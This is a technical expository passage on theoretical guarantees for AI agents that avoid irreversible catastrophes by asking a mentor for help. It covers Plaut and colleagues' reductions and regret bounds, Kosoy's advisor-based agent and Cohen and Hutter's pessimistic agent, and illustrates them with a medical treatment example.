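The impossible case requires a class of mentor policies whose complexity grows without limit. The positive results assume that the class is learnable in the ordinary online sense. In the simplest version, this means the class has a finite Littlestone dimension d, which is the smallest limit on mistakes that a learner can guarantee for any sequence of cases if it sees the right answer after each one. The 2025 paper uses three reductions to turn such a learner into an agent that earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

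For example, suppose a reading falls on a scale from 0 to 1 with about a million steps, and the mentor gives a drug whenever the reading is above some cut-off. A learner that always tries the middle of the remaining range halves the number of possible cut-offs with every mistake, so d is 20.

#### Learning from occasional answers

The base learner needs an answer after every prediction, which would mean asking the mentor about every patient. The reduction instead asks about randomly chosen patients, on average k out of T, and trains the learner only on those. Because the choice is random, the mistakes on these patients are on average k/T of all mistakes. The expected total is therefore at most T/k times the base learner's bound. With 31,600 questions about a million patients, a bound of 20 mistakes becomes a bound of about 632 on the expected total.

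This step assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to the class (realizability), but not that the mentor is optimal. Without realizability, standard learners have regret on the order of √T, which is too large for the later steps.

#### Asking in unfamiliar cases

The next reduction limits the damage from each mistake. For every patient, the learner proposes a treatment. The agent then looks for an earlier case within distance ε in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that treatment. If it finds one, it follows the proposal. Otherwise it asks the mentor, follows the advice and stores the case.

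Suppose the mentor gave the drug at a reading of 0.5200, the true cut-off is 0.5198, and the agent gives the drug at 0.5195. This is a mistake, but by local generalization it adds at most 0.0005L to the risk. In general a mistake costs at most Lε, so

loss in the chance of survival ≤ L × ε × (T/k) × (base learner's mistakes).

The table uses L = 1 and the values of k and ε that Plaut and colleagues (2025) recommend for charts with one reading.

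| Patients | Patients chosen at random for questions | ε | Most mistakes expected | Most survival chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 3.2% | 0.001 | 632 | 0.63 |
| 10⁸ | 1% | 0.0001 | 2,000 | 0.20 |
| 10¹² | 0.1% | 0.000001 | 20,000 | 0.02 |

The number of mistakes grows with T, but the loss from each one shrinks faster. The agent also has to ask about unfamiliar cases, but this adds relatively few questions when there is only one reading. This chain of reductions passes the test for survival because the loss is proportional to the base learner's mistakes and is zero if there are none. But the bound is useful only with far more than a million patients.

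#### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent that avoids catastrophe as well as the mentor might still earn little reward. The last reduction rules this out if the agent's guarantee holds for every risk function that satisfies local generalization, and it requires no change to the algorithm. Regret now compares the rewards from two separate courses of treatment that start from the same state, one run by the mentor and the other by the agent. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the regret is T − 1.

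In the states the agent reaches, its choices earn almost as much as the mentor's would. The proof must also limit how much worse those states are than the ones the mentor would reach. Plaut and colleagues let μ be the probability of moving into a particular set of states. Because the agent never observes μ, a single run satisfies the catastrophe bound, R, for every such set at once. The probability of being in any given set at any given step therefore differs between the agent and the mentor by at most R. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total regret is at most (T + 1)R. For 10¹² steps in the example, R is 0.02, so the agent loses at most about 2% of the maximum reward.

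According to the paper, this is the first no-regret guarantee for problems with irreversible actions and infinitely many states.

### What the mentor and the distance measure must provide

The agent can be only as safe as its mentor. If the mentor has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, matching the mentor gives little assurance of safety. Plaut and colleagues suggest in the 2024 paper that it may be better to avoid applications for which no mentor is nearly always safe. The mentor must also be available whenever the agent asks, and must answer before the agent acts. This is plausible when a surgeon supervises a robot, but less so when a system makes thousands of decisions a second.

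A mentor does have one advantage over the judge in Christiano's model, because a mentor only has to demonstrate safe behaviour and doesn't have to spot danger in someone else's. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, point out that a person may fail to recognise a complicated plan that leads to disaster, yet never carry out such a plan unaided.

The similarity measure is harder to supply. The agent doesn't need to know L or how the measure works, but it must be able to calculate the distance from a new case to the nearest stored one. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has. Their example is two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm and the other 3.1 mm. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would wrongly treat the spots as similar. They reply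 that a better encoding would place the spots far apart. Building that encoding would require knowing where the risk jumps.

The assumption is difficult to drop because, without it, a single mistake can be certain to cause catastrophe even when the case looks familiar, so the agent would have to make no mistakes. The 2024 paper proves that avoiding all mistakes is impossible even for some classes that are easy to learn. The proofs that assume a finite Littlestone dimension allow an adversary to choose the patients, but they do not cover somebody who alters a chart so that an unfamiliar patient looks familiar.

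The number of readings matters most in practice. With n readings, the bounds on average regret and on the share of patients the agent asks about both shrink like T^(−1/(2n+2)), ignoring other factors.

| Readings | Value for a million patients | Patients needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 10⁸ |
| 5 | 32% | 10²⁴ |
| 20 | 72% | 10⁸⁴ |

The agent needs a stored case near almost every possible chart, and the number of such cases grows exponentially with n. Earlier work by Ortner and Ryabko on infinite state spaces has the same exponent even though it assumes that every error is recoverable, so irreversible mistakes do not cause this growth. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of past records would help, because the mentor would no longer have to cover the whole space by answering questions. The final algorithm also requires a lot of computation, and they do not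 consider it ready for practical use.

### Agents that reason about possible worlds

Kosoy's agent needs no similarity measure. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses, one of which must be true. Each hypothesis describes how patients respond to treatment and how the advisor behaves. The advisor never enters a trap, and in every state it has at least some small probability of taking an action that is optimal in the long run.

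The agent repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would sometimes take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers possible. If so, the action is safe. Otherwise the agent lets the advisor act and learns from the result. The agent discards any hypothesis whose probability becomes very low, so there is a small risk that it discards the true one.

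Because the advisor is sometimes optimal, Kosoy can compare the agent with the best possible policy, whereas Plaut and colleagues compare theirs with the mentor. For a planning horizon of a million steps, the regret is on the order of 32,000 steps' reward, or 3.2%, and the agent consults the advisor on the order of 32 times. These figures leave out a factor that grows like N^(3/2) for N hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses the factor is 1,000, so the regret bound guarantees nothing unless the horizon exceeds about 10¹² steps. The analysis also requires a finite number of states, so it does not apply to a hospital where no two charts are identical.

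Cohen and Hutter allow infinitely many hypotheses and environments that can depend on everything that has happened so far. Their agent selects models of the world, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward among those models. It defers to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to earn much more, or when every policy has a worst-case reward of zero.

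This pessimism makes the agent avoid causing events that have never happened before. For any such event E, consider a twin of the true model that is identical until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. As long as E has not happened, no observation can distinguish the two, so the twin's probability stays a fixed fraction c of the true model's. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the twin in its set, and any plan that causes E immediately has a worst-case reward of zero. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time without the mentor is at most

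(1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the prior probability of the true model. If w is 1% and c is 0.001, keeping this risk below 1% requires a β of 0.9999999.

The designers never have to describe E, which is a considerable advantage over having to list forbidden treatments, though the agent's class of models must be able to recognise E without too much computation. But the theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid a new kind of disaster may also refuse to be the first to try a new cure.

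Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's and that the probability that it asks the mentor for help goes to zero. They compare the two policies from the agent's current situation, so the first result could hold even for an agent already in a trap. They give no rate for either limit, and the agent is computationally intractable except with very simple model classes.
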